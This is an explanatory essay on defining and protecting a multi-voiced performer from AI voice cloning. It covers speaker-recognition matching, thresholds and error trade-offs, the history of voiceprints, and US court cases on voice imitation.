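# Protecting a performer from AI imitation when the performer has many voices

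## Why "do not reproduce this person" is hard to define

Voice generators produce speech or singing in a chosen voice, either from written text or by converting a recording of somebody else. A clone is synthetic speech or singing that imitates a particular real person, and current systems can make one from a few seconds of that person's audio. Voice professionals have organised in response. Kato (2026), in *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution*, mentions a campaign that 26 professional Japanese voice actors launched in 2024 against unauthorised generative AI. Performers often ask developers for some version of one rule, "do not reproduce this person". The rule is fairly clear for someone with a single familiar voice, but a voice actor or singer may have dozens, which makes it unclear what "this person" covers.

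Joan Tilley, an invented voice actor, narrates audiobooks in her own voice. She plays a ten-year-old boy in a cartoon and an old woman with a cracked, breathy delivery in a video game. She has also recorded whispered relaxation tracks and an album of folk songs. Together these voices are her range, which is modest by professional standards. The dataset behind *Investigation for Relative Voice Impression Estimation* (2026) contains recordings of one actor reading the same text in 52 speaking styles, including "sleepy" and "urgent".

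Suppose a developer promises that its generator will not reproduce Tilley, which makes her a protected performer. An audiobook in a copy of her narrating voice surely breaks the promise. The cartoon boy speaking new lines probably does too, although a listener who knows only the audiobooks would not recognise her in him. A synthetic whisper is more doubtful, since whispering removes the pitch of the voice and makes it harder to tell one woman from another. A user might also upload her narration and have the program turn it into a troll, a voice she has never performed. The program has used her recordings, yet no audience would connect the result with her. Another user might type "hoarse old woman, kindly, a little mocking" and get something very close to her game character, without knowing that Tilley exists.

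### What the rule has to contain

Arguments about such cases tend to confuse three parts of the rule. The first is a definition of the person, meaning the set of voices that count as Tilley's. The second is a test for whether a given output falls inside that set. The third is the action that follows a breach. The developer may refuse the request, alter the voice until it no longer resembles her, or mark the audio as synthetic, or a platform may take the recording down.

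The action taken against a suspected imitation limits which tests can be used to identify it. A generator that refuses requests has to decide within moments, without a human listener, while a court that awards damages can hear witnesses for a week. The action also affects how much harm a mistake does. An unnecessary label on a clip does little harm, but a mistaken takedown may remove another actor's paid work.

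The *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), a US Senate bill, would cover a highly realistic computer-generated representation that is "readily identifiable as the voice or visual likeness of an individual". On its own, this phrase leaves open who must recognise the individual, and whether the cartoon boy is "the voice" of Tilley. The bill is more concrete about the actions it covers. According to Senator Blackburn's office, in *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, it would make people and companies liable for distributing an unauthorised replica, and platforms liable for hosting one they know the person depicted did not authorise. Uploaders could object through a counter-notice procedure.

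The bill also defines a "digital fingerprint" as an identifier unique to one piece of material, not to a voice, as the term might suggest. Software can use it to find further copies of a file that somebody has already judged unlawful, but not to find a new clip in which the same cloned boy speaks different words.

None of this is law. S&P Global (2026) reported in June that the Senate Judiciary Committee had advanced the bill unanimously, with support from Hollywood, the recording industry and large technology firms. On 30 September, Senator Ted Cruz blocked a bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that would let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Blackburn's bill appears to be the same one.

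### How a generator comes to sound like someone

Tilley's voice can reach the output by several routes, and a safeguard against one of them may do nothing about the others.

A developer may train a model on Joan Tilley's recordings, deliberately or because they were in a large collection of scraped audio. A user may then be able to produce her voice without supplying any audio. In zero-shot cloning, the user uploads a few seconds of speech and the system copies the voice without retraining, so removing every recording of Tilley from the training data would not prevent this. If the model has learned to connect names with voices, a user can also request her voice by typing her name. A filter can easily block "Joan Tilley", but blocking the name of the cartoon boy requires somebody to compile a list of her characters, and the boy may belong to a studio that has every right to keep using his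 name.

A voice generated from a text description, which engineers call a designed voice, has no real person as its target, so a likeness to Tilley may be pure chance. Kato describes a company that does everything properly, cloning one actor with her consent, but then faces a claim from a second actor whom the clone happens to resemble. A soundalike, which is either a real person or a voice made without copying the performer, raises the same difficulty. In 2024 OpenAI announced that it would halt the use of one ChatGPT voice after Scarlett Johansson called it "eerily similar" to her own, as Yamaguchi recalls in *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case*.

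Listeners cannot tell from the output alone how a voice came to resemble a real person's, and even an experimenter may be unable to find out. When some designed voices in Kato's tests matched real actors, coincidence was the more likely explanation, but the generator's developer had not disclosed its training data, and Kato could not rule out that the model had partly memorised someone's voice. A rule that forbids only deliberate copying therefore needs evidence about prompts, uploads and training data. Forbidding resemblance instead would remove that need, but it would also catch people who copied nobody.

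### How software compares voices

Most proposals for automatic enforcement rely on speaker recognition, which engineers developed for banking, telephone security and forensic work. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual process. Software extracts acoustic measurements from a recording, and a neural network trained to tell many speakers apart condenses them into a speaker embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers. Training moves embeddings of the same speaker closer together and those of different speakers further apart.

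The software compares two recordings by comparing their embeddings, commonly using cosine similarity, which *ReDimNet2+* (2026) applies to four-second clips. For embeddings *a* and *b*, cosine similarity is (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|), the cosine of the angle between them, and it ranges from −1 to 1. A score near 1 means the embeddings point in almost the same direction.

To protect Tilley in this way, the developer first enrols her by computing embeddings from known recordings of her and storing them. This takes little audio. *Using the enrollment gallery as evidence* (2026), which concerns software that labels known speakers in a recording, uses 12 to 60 seconds per person. Somebody then chooses a threshold, the score above which the system declares a match. The paper's system applies one threshold to everybody on its list.

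Two errors are possible. A false match links audio to the wrong person, and a miss fails to link it to the right one. *Koopman Regularized Deep Speech Disentanglement for Speaker Verification* (2026) sets out the standard calculation. The false-match rate is the share of different-speaker comparisons that score at or above the threshold, and the miss rate is the share of same-speaker comparisons that score below it. Imagine that a developer has enrolled Tilley's narrating voice and tests the system on 100 clips of her and 1,000 clips of other people. Sixty of her clips are narration or ordinary talk. The rest are the boy, the old woman, whispering and singing. The figures are invented:

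| Threshold | Tilley's clips missed (of 100) | Other people's clips matched (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 40 | 5 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 50 |
| 0.45 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.30 | 3 | 300 |

Lowering the threshold matches more of Tilley's speech, but also more of other people's. At 0.45, both error rates are 10%. This is the equal error rate, the figure researchers most often quote when they compare systems. It summarizes how well a system separates speakers, but the threshold that produces it is not a recommended setting.

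The reason is that the protected voice is rare. Say that a platform receives 10,000 clips, of which 100 imitate Tilley, and assume generously that clones score just as her recordings do. At a threshold of 0.45, the system catches 90 clones but also flags 990 clips of other people, so eleven flags in twelve are wrong. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology builds this problem into its speaker-recognition tests. Its 2024 plan assumes that the target speaker is present in one comparison in 100, or one in 200, and treats misses and false matches as equally serious (NIST, 2024). In the first case, the error score is the miss rate plus 99 times the false-match rate. Lower is better, and a system that never reports a match scores 1. Tilley's system scores 10 at the threshold of 0.45, ten times as high as a system that never reports a match. At 0.70 it scores 0.9, which is barely better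 than never reporting a match, and if only one clip in 200 is a clone, it scores 1.4, which is worse.

Tilley would object to counting the errors equally, and she might be right. But 0.55 is a better setting than 0.70 only if a missed clone counts more than about 22 times as much as a wrongful match. Under most weightings, then, a platform that screens large volumes of audio has reason to be strict. The 40 clips it misses at the strict setting may well be those of the boy, the old woman, the whispers and the songs.

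### Too narrow and too wide

A definition based on Tilley's everyday voice leaves most of her work unprotected. Yang and colleagues reject the comparison with fingerprints implied by "voiceprint", a term engineers often use for an embedding. Emotion, illness, age, the listener and deliberate disguise all change a voice, so one speaker produces a range of embeddings, which may overlap with another speaker's. How well speakers can be told apart depends on the distance between them relative to how much each one varies.

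Performers vary their voices widely, and standard tests give little indication of how much this raises error rates in speaker recognition. *Speech After Gender* (2024) tested two systems that had equal error rates of 0.80% and 0.92% on a common benchmark. On recordings of speakers who deliberately varied their voices, the rates rose to 29.00% and 21.52%. Both systems did about as well on another collection absent from their training data as they did on the benchmark, so unfamiliar audio alone does not explain the rise.

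Some changes of voice make a speaker harder to recognize than others. In *InterBias-SV* (2026), the average equal error rate across 12 systems was 14.8% when both recordings contained normal speech and 20.9% when one of them was whispered. When one was shouted, the rate was only 16.2% or 17.1%, depending on which of the two recordings the system had enrolled. The systems differed so much that the averages are a poor guide to any one of them. Still, Tilley's relaxation tracks look harder to protect than her shouting would be.

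A wider definition can protect more of a performer's voices, but it also raises the risk of false matches. Kato argues that protecting a voice actor means protecting all of that actor's performed voices, which seems right for Tilley because the boy is a large part of her living. The developer could enrol all five of her voices and declare a match if an output resembles any of them, but each enrolled voice gives other people another chance to match by accident. If each one produces false matches at the strict setting's 0.5% rate, the five together may produce up to 2.5%. On NIST's weighting for one target in 100, those false matches alone would give an error score of about 2.5, more than twice the score for flagging nothing.

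Accidental matches would also affect some people more than others. Many women play boys in cartoons and aim for much the same sound. Some people sound alike without acting. *Audio-Visual Kinship Verification* (2019) recounts a British study of 49 pairs of identical twins in which the equal error rate was 0.4% across all speakers and 5.2% on the twins. Trained performers may be affected more than most people, since Kato's study of 1,168 Japanese voice actors found their voices crowded together in the embedding space. A wide definition of Tilley therefore puts at risk the colleagues who compete with her for parts and have an equal claim to their own voices.

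People who want to protect performers have answered this difficulty in four ways. Engineers who build recognition and detection software tend to favour a measured voice signature, under which an output breaks the rule if its embedding is close enough to the performer's. Performers, record companies and some courts ask whether an audience would recognise the performer. The Tokyo District Court broadly took this approach when it held that an AI clone of the anime actor Kenjiro Tsuda's voice infringed his publicity rights, a ruling that Yamaguchi reported. Civil-liberties groups, impressionists and many developers want a narrow right that forbids passing off a clone as the real person but leaves style, characters and accidental resemblance free. Performers' unions and companies that license voices would put less weight on resemblance. They would require developers to get permission from anyone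 whose voice they use, and would require a mark on every synthetic voice.

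## Defining the person by a measured voice signature

A measured voice signature defines Joan Tilley as a region of embedding space, and any output that falls inside that region counts as a reproduction of her.

This definition lets a developer apply the rule before anybody complains. Two engineers with the same software and the same recordings will get the same answer about a given clip. Tilley can check the promise herself by generating a thousand imitations and counting how many get through, and her colleagues can count how often the software misidentifies their voices as hers. The rule also covers unknown performers, because a beginner with a minute of clean audio can enrol on the same terms as a celebrity. A test based on audience recognition would favour stars, since listeners can recognise only voices they already know.

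Brown, Kirchhübel and Cuthbert (2023) point out in *Using speech synthesis to explain automatic speaker recognition* that certain zero-shot voice generators compute speaker embeddings in the same way as speaker-recognition software. Such a generator converts the uploaded sample into an embedding before it makes any sound, so its developer could check that embedding against a list of protected performers with little extra work.

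### From a recording to a decision

Long and short clips produce embeddings of the same length, but Yang and colleagues point out that a clip of a few seconds may contain too few speech sounds to represent the speaker well.

According to Kato, a cosine similarity threshold that suits one set of recording conditions often fails in another, so deployed systems add as many as three further steps when comparing two embeddings.

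Score normalisation adjusts a similarity score for how closely the two voices resemble other people's, so the same raw score counts for less when the clip sounds like many people. The software compares both the clip and Tilley's enrolled embedding with a cohort of unrelated speakers, and calculates the mean and standard deviation of each set of scores. If *s* is the score between the clip and Tilley, the normalised score is ½[(*s* − *m*₁)/*d*₁ + (*s* − *m*₂)/*d*₂], where *m*₁ and *d*₁ are the mean and standard deviation for the clip, and *m*₂ and *d*₂ are those for Tilley. Suppose that *s* is 0.5, that Tilley averages 0.2 against the cohort, and that both standard deviations are 0.1. A clip of an unusual voice that averages 0.1 against the cohort then gets a normalised score of 3.5, while a clip of a more common voice that averages 0.3 gets 2.5.

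Probabilistic scoring, usually by a method called probabilistic linear discriminant analysis, treats each embedding as a point typical of the speaker plus a deviation peculiar to that recording. Engineers estimate from many people's recordings how far apart speakers lie and how widely one speaker's recordings scatter. For embeddings *x*₁ and *x*₂, the score is the logarithm of

*p*(*x*₁, *x*₂ | same speaker) / *p*(*x*₁, *x*₂ | different speakers).

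Differences that often occur within one person's speech then get little weight. But the standard model assumes that everyone's voice varies in the same way. If the training speakers mostly used their everyday voices, the distance between Tilley's narration and her cartoon boy voice will count as good evidence of two people.

The fraction above is a likelihood ratio. A value of 10 means that the two embeddings are ten times as probable if one person made both recordings as if two people did. Software seldom produces reliable ratios without calibration, so engineers typically rescale its scores using comparisons whose answers they know. How common clones are and how serious each type of error is then determine the threshold for declaring a match. If one clip in 100 imitates Tilley and both types of error are equally serious, the system should declare a match only when the ratio exceeds 99.

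Much of the confidence in this technology comes from a benchmark called VoxCeleb1-O. Yang and colleagues report that the ECAPA-TDNN network design achieved an equal error rate of 0.87% on it in 2020, and that a later system, which added a model pretrained on large amounts of speech, reached 0.39%. If Tilley's software performed that well on the earlier example of 10,000 clips, it would catch nearly all of the 100 clones and wrongly flag about 39 other clips, compared with 990 for the invented system.

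VoxCeleb1 contains speech by 1,251 people, mostly celebrities in YouTube interviews, and VoxCeleb1-O consists of nearly 38,000 pairs of clips from 40 of them. The varied microphones and background noise make the recordings realistic in some ways. But people generally speak as themselves in interviews, and a performer's protection depends on the voices she uses when she isn't speaking as herself. Yang and colleagues warn against reading the two figures as error rates for any particular case, and accuracy does fall when speakers change style.

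### Enrolling a performer with several voices

A developer can store Tilley's range as one averaged vector for all her recordings, as one for each style, or as a separate vector for every clip. In the last two designs, the software scores a new clip against each stored vector and keeps the best score.

An average of a performer's voices works poorly when the voices differ a lot. Let *a* and *b* be embeddings of two of her voices, each scaled to length 1, with a cosine similarity of 0.2. Their average, *m* = (*a* + *b*)/2, has a squared length of (1 + 1 + 0.4)/4 = 0.6, so its length is about 0.775. Since *a* · *m* = (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6, the cosine between *a* and *m* is 0.6/0.775, or about 0.77, and the same is true for *b*. At a threshold of 0.5, the system easily recognises both voices. A third voice that she did not enrol, with a cosine of 0.2 to each of the others, scores 0.2/0.775, or about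 0.26, against the average, so the system misses it.

Enrolling the third voice solves that problem but weakens the match for the first two. If *n* voices all have a cosine of 0.2 with one another, each has a cosine of √((1 + 0.2(*n* − 1))/*n*) with their average. This is 0.60 for five voices, but at 17 it drops below 0.5 and the system no longer recognises any of them. Real styles are unlikely to be so evenly spread, but a system that relies on an average can still fail to recognise the performers with the widest ranges.

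Storing the voices separately avoids this but creates a different risk. In the example below, Tilley has enrolled five voices, again with a cosine similarity of 0.2 between any two, and the threshold is 0.5. The figures are invented, and the first row assumes that a new clip reproduces the stored embedding perfectly, which no real clip would.

| New clip | Score against the average | Best score against the five voices |
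|---|---|---|
| One of Tilley's enrolled voices | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| A sixth voice of hers, with a cosine of 0.2 to each of the five | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| A colleague who resembles the boy (0.55) but not the other voices (0.1 each) | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| A colleague who slightly resembles all five voices (0.35 each) | 0.58 | 0.35 |

Separate vectors wrongly match the colleague who also plays boys, while the average wrongly matches someone who has a little in common with each of Tilley's voices. That shared element might be the sound of Tilley's throat and mouth, which the developer wants to capture, or her accent or the studio's microphone.

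Keeping every clip spares the developer from sorting recordings into styles and captures some of the variation within each style. But the best of 500 scores will tend to be higher than the best of five, so a prolific performer gets a larger region than a beginner, leaving less room for her colleagues. If somebody leaves another actor's line in the files, that actor's voice falls inside the region too. One vector per style seems better for Tilley. It would let the developer set a strict threshold for the boy, whom many women could play, and a looser one for her narration.

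A voice signature protects the voices that a performer has recorded and enrolled, plus any others whose measurements happen to be similar. No design reliably protects the performer's remaining voices.

### Searching for many performers at once

A platform that protects a thousand performers compares every clip with all of them. Suppose each performer's region has a false-match rate of 0.1%. If the errors are independent, a clip that imitates none of the performers has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of matching none of them, so about 63% of such clips are wrongly matched to at least one performer. If every performer enrols five voices, each with a 0.1% false-match rate, that figure exceeds 99%.

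Errors are not really independent, because a clip that falsely matches one husky-voiced woman will probably match others. The false matches will therefore be concentrated in fewer clips. But with one region per performer, the platform must still expect an average of one false match per innocent clip. To keep the share of innocent clips that match anybody near 1%, it would need a false-match rate of about one in 100,000 for each performer. VoxCeleb1-O has too few pairs to measure a rate that low.

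The difficulty largely disappears in a dispute where a performer has already named herself as the target, because the software then has to check only one person. Screening audio of unknown origin is harder. Kato wrote in July 2026 that no court or platform was using a fixed similarity threshold against a roster in quite the way he tested, but several services now match likenesses or voices.

YouTube's likeness detection began with faces. According to YouTube, a creator submitted identification and a short video of their face, and software checked each new upload once for that face. YouTube later opened the tool to celebrities who have no channel (*Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry*, 2026). In September, Macdonald (2026), in *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*, described voice as an extra layer meant to make matches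 more accurate, although Stout, in *Made on YouTube 2026*, wrote that voice would arrive later. If voice only supplements a face match, it would presumably do little to detect imitation in an audiobook, which has no face to match.

Singers have had a more direct tool since 4 December. Diab (2026), in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*, announced that YouTube had begun to scan for AI-generated content that imitates the singing voice of any artist who opts in. The artist can then request removal or leave the content up. Flynn (2026), in *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music*, notes that artists cannot yet earn money from what the tool finds. Rights holders, by contrast, can do so through Content ID, YouTube's older system for finding copyrighted material.

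Letting the artist review matches makes each error less harmful, but it doesn't make errors rare. At a false-match rate of 0.1%, every million innocent clips would put a thousand wrongful matches in an artist's queue. Diab gave no error rate or threshold, and did not explain how the tool treats a singer with several distinct voices. In earlier instructions, YouTube told creators that audio matching would draw on the videos they had uploaded themselves, and that it might later ask for a voice sample. Tilley's own channel might therefore supply her folk songs and her whispering, but not the cartoon boy, whose voice would be on the studio's channel.

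Parakeet Inc.'s *Whose Voice is that Synthesized Audio?* (2026) describes Paramatch, a free demonstration built for Japanese voice actors. It accepts a clip of up to 30 seconds and returns the three speakers in its database whose voice quality is closest, with a similarity score for each. Such a ranking produces three names even when the person behind the clip is not in the database, so users must judge whether the top score is high enough to be meaningful. Parakeet says the results are for reference only and unsuitable as a basis for legal judgments, and it has asked actors and agencies to help test the tool on real cases. The company does not specify in its announcement which of an actor's voices the database holds.

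The University of Eastern Finland's *About the Website* describes a demonstration that compares a visitor's voice with those of public figures, including 38,000 people recorded on YouTube. In the site's terms, the University of Eastern Finland (2026) calls the results estimates and tells visitors not to rely on them for legal purposes.

### What happened to "voiceprints"

Courts have relied on voice measurements before. Yang and colleagues trace the idea to Bell Telephone Laboratories, where C.H.G. Gray and G.A. Kopp completed a classified report in 1944 on identifying speakers in intercepted enemy radio traffic. They proposed using spectrograms, which show a sound's energy across time and frequency. But they expected a speaker's patterns to vary with conditions, and they wanted to know how common each vocal feature was, since a feature that many people share is weak evidence of identity.

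Lawrence Kersta dropped most of that caution in 1962. He placed spectrograms of ten common words side by side, judged them mainly by eye and reported correct identifications in 99.65% of cases. The right speaker was always among the candidates, so his experiments could not measure how often an examiner would wrongly identify someone when the real speaker was absent. The real speaker is also absent whenever an innocent clip is checked against a roster of enrolled performers.

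Later tests produced less favorable results. At Michigan State University, 29 trained examiners made 34,996 comparisons. In conditions meant to resemble police work, their false identification rate was about 6% and their false elimination rate about 13%. The researchers estimated that these rates would drop to 2% and 5% if examiners could decline to answer, which would leave about a quarter of the comparisons undecided. FBI examiners later reported error rates of 0.31% and 0.53%, but they reached a decision in only 34.8% of 2,000 comparisons.

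In *People v. King* (1968), Kersta told a court that his method was about as accurate as fingerprinting. Seven defence witnesses opposed him, and one showed that a person could produce quite different spectrograms without trying to disguise their voice. Kersta conceded that his process was an art and his opinion entirely subjective, and the appeal court ruled that the method was too uncertain to use when a defendant's life or liberty might be at stake. Other courts continued to admit such evidence. In 1979 the US National Research Council found that neither theory nor representative data adequately supported the method's assumptions about how much one speaker's voice varies and how much different speakers' voices overlap. By the late 1990s forensic scientists had largely stopped using the method, although Yang and colleagues found that Japan's National Research Institute of Police Science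 still described "individual identification by voiceprint" on its website.

An embedding is a far better tool than a spectrogram judged by eye, but the Council's two doubts still apply, especially to a performer who has many voices and works among people trained to produce similar ones.

In place of voiceprints, Yang and colleagues recommend an approach that uses the likelihood ratio, which makes the choice of comparison group explicit. Suppose a clip scores about 0.6 against Tilley's cartoon boy, and scores in that range occur in 20% of comparisons between two real recordings of the boy and in 1% of comparisons between the boy and women in general. The likelihood ratio is then 20. Among women who play boys in cartoons, however, such scores might occur in 10% of comparisons, which would reduce the ratio to 2. If an actor from that group is the likely alternative, the score is weak evidence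 that the voice is Tilley's.

The ratio also does not show how the resemblance arose. Tilley's real recordings should match her signature at least as well as a clone does. Similarly, YouTube warned creators that its face tool might show them authentic footage of themselves. A platform therefore needs a second test to determine whether the audio is synthetic.

Defenders of the signature can accept nearly all of this history. Kersta needed voices to be unique because he wanted to distinguish one person from everybody else. A platform flagging clips for review needs only a score that separates most clones of Tilley from most other audio. Yang and colleagues themselves note that good test results can demonstrate useful discrimination but not uniqueness.

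This is a good answer when a person reviews the match and the software is allowed to abstain, as the FBI's examiners did in nearly two-thirds of their comparisons. It is weaker for a generator, which must either produce the voice or refuse. If the generator refuses a voice near the edge of Tilley's region, it denies someone else that voice based on a score that may mean very little.

A system can also protect performers well on average but protect some of them poorly. Yang and colleagues cite a comparison of four kinds of speaker-recognition system, from older statistical models to ECAPA-TDNN, in which some people remained hard to recognise even as average performance improved. To learn whether she is one of them, Tilley would need the developer to test its system on recordings of her in each of the voices it had promised to protect.

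## Defining the person by what an audience recognises

Courts have usually decided disputes about imitation by considering whom listeners think they are hearing, rather than by relying on measurements. On this approach, a generator reproduces Joan Tilley when people who know her work mistake its output for her, regardless of how close the embeddings are.

The argument for this definition is that an imitator's gain and much of the harm to the performer both depend on the audience recognising her. A bank that puts a copy of Tilley's narrating voice in its commercials wants the trust that audiobook listeners place in her, and it gets that trust only if they recognise her. Listeners who believe she works for the bank may think less of her, and a rival bank may no longer want to hire her.

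The definition also suits a performer with many voices. Nobody has to enrol the cartoon boy's voice, because it counts as Tilley's once enough people know it is hers. The troll voice that a user made from her narration does not count, because it reminds nobody of her. Similarity scores may not match what her listeners recognise, since a rough imitation may score low and still fool them, while a voice that scores high may remind them of no one.

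American courts developed this approach before voice generators existed, in two cases about singers who refused to do commercials.

### Bette Midler and Tom Waits

In 1985 Ford's advertising agency, Young & Rubicam, was making television commercials with popular songs of the 1970s. It tried to hire the singers who had made the songs famous, and used soundalikes in the ten cases where it couldn't. Bette Midler's manager turned the agency down as soon as he learned the call was about a commercial. The agency then went to Ula Hedwig, who had sung backup for Midler for ten years. It played her Midler's recording of "Do You Want To Dance" and told her to sound as much like it as possible.

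The agency had a licence for the song and used neither Midler's name nor her picture. The trial judge compared its behaviour to that of "the average thief" but knew of no legal principle against imitating a voice. But on appeal, Noonan (1988) held in *Midler v. Ford Motor Co* that sellers commit a wrong in California when they deliberately imitate a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product.

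Noonan based this rule on judge-made law because the statutes did not supply it. Copyright protects a recording but not the voice in it. California's publicity statute covers the use of a person's "voice", but the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's. Noonan also relied on an earlier case in which a racing driver had sued a cigarette company over a commercial that showed his car. The driver's face was not visible, but some viewers had correctly identified him from the car's markings. Noonan reasoned that a voice identifies a person better than a car's markings do. He also inferred that Midler's voice was valuable to the agency because it had tried to hire her.

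The evidence of recognition was thin. Several people told Midler that the commercial sounded exactly like her record, and friends told Hedwig they had thought it was Midler. An entertainment manager with no connection to Midler swore that he had thought so too. This was enough to send the case to trial, where company officials conceded that Hedwig had instructions to imitate Midler, as the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported.

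For Noonan, it was enough that Hedwig had copied Midler's voice on one recording. He did not ask whether Midler sounded the same in conversation or on her other albums. A singer with several voices could presumably claim any of them on the same basis, but would have to show that the public knew that voice. Tilley's folk singing might qualify if the album sold well, but her whispered tracks probably would not.

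The ruling covers singers, so it is unclear whether it also covers the cartoon boy's voice. Noonan did discuss a similar case, in which the actor Bert Lahr sued over a cleaning product commercial where a cartoon duck spoke in an imitation of his voice. Another appeals court had allowed Lahr's claim of unfair competition. Noonan thought the case was similar to Midler's, but he would not rely on unfair competition because Midler did not make commercials and so was not competing with Ford. He also declined to say that every imitation of a voice in advertising is unlawful.

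Four years later the same appeals court heard a case about a radio commercial for Frito-Lay corn chips. The agency Tracy-Locke had written the commercial and modelled it on "Step Right Up", a 1976 Tom Waits song that parodies advertising patter. Waits has a gravelly singing voice and had often said in interviews that musicians should not do commercials. The agency first tried a singer with a deep, bluesy voice, whom executives disliked. It then found Stephen Carter, a Dallas musician who had spent ten years perfecting an imitation of Waits.

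The commercial's musical director warned Carter that he sounded too much like Waits to get the job, but Carter was hired. At the session, the executive producer asked him to tone the imitation down, but nobody liked the result, so the producer recorded a second version with another singer as a precaution. An agency manager called a lawyer, who thought a lawsuit would fail because the law does not protect a musical style. The manager had told the lawyer only that the music had the same feeling, not that the singer sounded like Waits. Frito-Lay heard both versions and chose Carter's.

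The jury awarded Waits $375,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages for the misuse of his voice. In *Waits v. Frito-Lay, Inc*, Boochever (1992) upheld both awards but struck out a further $100,000 for false endorsement under federal trademark law, because it compensated Waits twice for the same loss.

The advertisers' main complaint about the trial was that the jury might have confused Waits's voice with his style. They admitted copying his style but denied copying his voice. The trial judge refused their request to explain to the jury that style includes mood, phrasing and timing, and that any singer may use another singer's style. There was a real danger of confusion because the same jurors could consider Waits's style when they decided the endorsement claim.

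Boochever was satisfied that the jury instructions as a whole had kept voice and style apart. The instructions on the voice claim mentioned only voice, and Waits's own lawyer had agreed in his closing speech that anyone could imitate style. The trial judge had also told the jurors that people familiar with Waits's voice must have believed he performed the commercial; it was not enough that the singer "reminded" them of him. Boochever observed in a footnote that this instruction added a requirement of actual confusion to the rule in *Midler*, and he expressly left open whether it was correct. The two cases therefore do not settle whether listeners must be fooled or need only recognise who is being imitated.

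The advertisers' experts testified that recognition depends on what a listener expects to hear, and that a similar style makes a voice easier to recognise. Boochever answered that their distinction between a distinctive voice and an identifiable one had no basis in law. He may be right, but that does not show that the experts were wrong about listeners. A gravelly singer performing rhymes modelled on "Step Right Up" will bring Waits to mind more readily than the same singer reading a weather forecast. Similarly, if a generator makes the cartoon boy speak his catchphrase, an audience may recognise the words and think they have recognised the voice.

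The ruling's approach to fame helps performers like Tilley. The advertisers wanted to exclude singers known only to their own fans. Boochever accepted a looser test, under which a large number of people across a relatively large area must know the voice, and treated differences in fame as a matter for damages. But Waits's listeners thought they were hearing Waits, and some telephoned him about the commercial. Millions of children may know the cartoon boy without having heard of Joan Tilley. A court could say either that they believed the boy's usual performer was speaking, whoever she is, or that they had no belief about Tilley at all.

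### Actors without famous names

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage are voice actors in New York who sued Lovo, a software company that sells a text-to-speech service, for imitating their voices. According to their complaint, anonymous buyers on the freelance marketplace Fiverr hired them to record scripts in 2019 and 2020. Lehrman's buyer paid him $1,200 and promised to use the recordings only for internal academic research. Sage's buyer paid her $400 and described hers as test scripts for radio advertisements, for internal use only. The buyers allegedly worked for Lovo. In 2023 the actors heard a podcast whose narrator sounded just like Lehrman. They then found that Lovo was offering its subscribers clones of both their voices under the names "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman".

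Lovo asked the court to dismiss the whole case. In July 2025, Oetken (2025) let part of it continue in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc*. He assumed that the actors' allegations were true, as a judge must at that stage. His opinion is a good guide to which laws apply to a voice clone, because the actors sued under nearly all of them.

Copyright did not cover the clones themselves. The owner of a sound recording can stop others from copying its actual sounds, but the US statute lets people make new recordings that "imitate or simulate" them. The clone "Kyle Snow" speaks sentences that Lehrman never recorded, so it has the same legal status as a cover version or an impersonation. Sage could still sue over a piece of her real recording that Lovo had played to investors. The claim that Lovo had infringed copyright by training its model on the recordings failed because the actors had not explained what training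 involves, but Oetken allowed them to try again.

Both trademark claims failed. The more important one alleged that the clones falsely suggested a connection between the actors and Lovo. A trademark identifies who is behind a product, and Oetken accepted that a voice can do that even if its owner is not a celebrity. But clients hire Lehrman and Sage largely for the tone and delivery of their voices, so the voices are mainly the product itself. Oetken compared them to the photographs of Babe Ruth in a baseball calendar, which identified the calendar's contents rather than its publisher. Ruth's daughters had lost their case even though everyone recognised him.

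Oetken was also concerned about a newcomer to the profession who happens to sound like Lehrman. This part of trademark law does not require knowledge or intent, so Lehrman could have sued the newcomer for speaking in their natural voice. A wide voice signature also puts such a newcomer at risk.

The actors did better under New York's Civil Rights Law, which gives them a right of publicity, the right to control commercial use of their name, likeness or voice. The law forbids using a living person's voice for advertising or trade without written consent, whether or not the person is famous. Lovo pointed out that a 2021 amendment mentions digital replicas only of dead people. Oetken replied that New York's courts had already treated computer-generated figures, and even cartoons, as pictures of a real person when people could recognise the subject. He saw no reason to read "voice" more narrowly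 than "picture". Noonan had read the same word in California's statute as covering only the performer's actual voice, so similar wording can give actors different protection in different states.

The actors still had to show that people could recognise them. They filed statements from industry professionals who had recognised their voices, and quoted Lovo's claim that its voices were "practically indistinguishable" from real ones. Lovo argued that the invented names protected it, since New York courts had often dismissed claims about fictional characters. Oetken answered that those characters had only shared some traits with the person suing, whereas Lovo had allegedly taken two entire voices. If a false name were a defence, anyone could avoid the law by giving a cloned voice a new name.

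The contract claim survived because Lovo's buyers had promised in writing to limit what they did with the recordings, and Lovo had allegedly broken that promise. Such a claim does not depend on whether anyone recognises the voice. If Lovo had blended Lehrman's voice with a dozen others until no one could recognise it, that would have weakened his publicity claim but not his contract claim.

For Tilley, the most useful part of the ruling is its choice of witnesses. Directors and fellow actors know her range much better than the public does, and they could identify a clone of the old woman even if players could not. The ruling is less clear about what belongs to "a voice". Oetken contrasted copying a whole voice with borrowing an attribute such as tone or pitch, and Tilley creates the boy's voice by changing those attributes. A clone of the boy copies his whole voice, but a court might treat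 him as a character who shares a few traits with her. Lehrman and Sage each complained about only one voice, so Oetken did not have to consider this question.

### A resemblance that may be an accident

Nobody disputed where the voices came from in Lovo's case, but that is the main dispute in David Greene's lawsuit against Google. Greene, who hosted the US public-radio programme *Morning Edition* for nearly a decade, sued in January 2026 over NotebookLM, a program that can turn a user's documents into a podcast-style conversation between two synthetic hosts. In his complaint, *Greene v. Google* (2026), he alleges that Google trained the software on his voice and that the male host has his sound, cadence and mannerisms. Google called the allegations "baseless", according to Neowin's *NPR host David Greene sues Google over NotebookLM voice*. The company says that the voice came from a professional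 actor whom it paid and that the resemblance is a coincidence.

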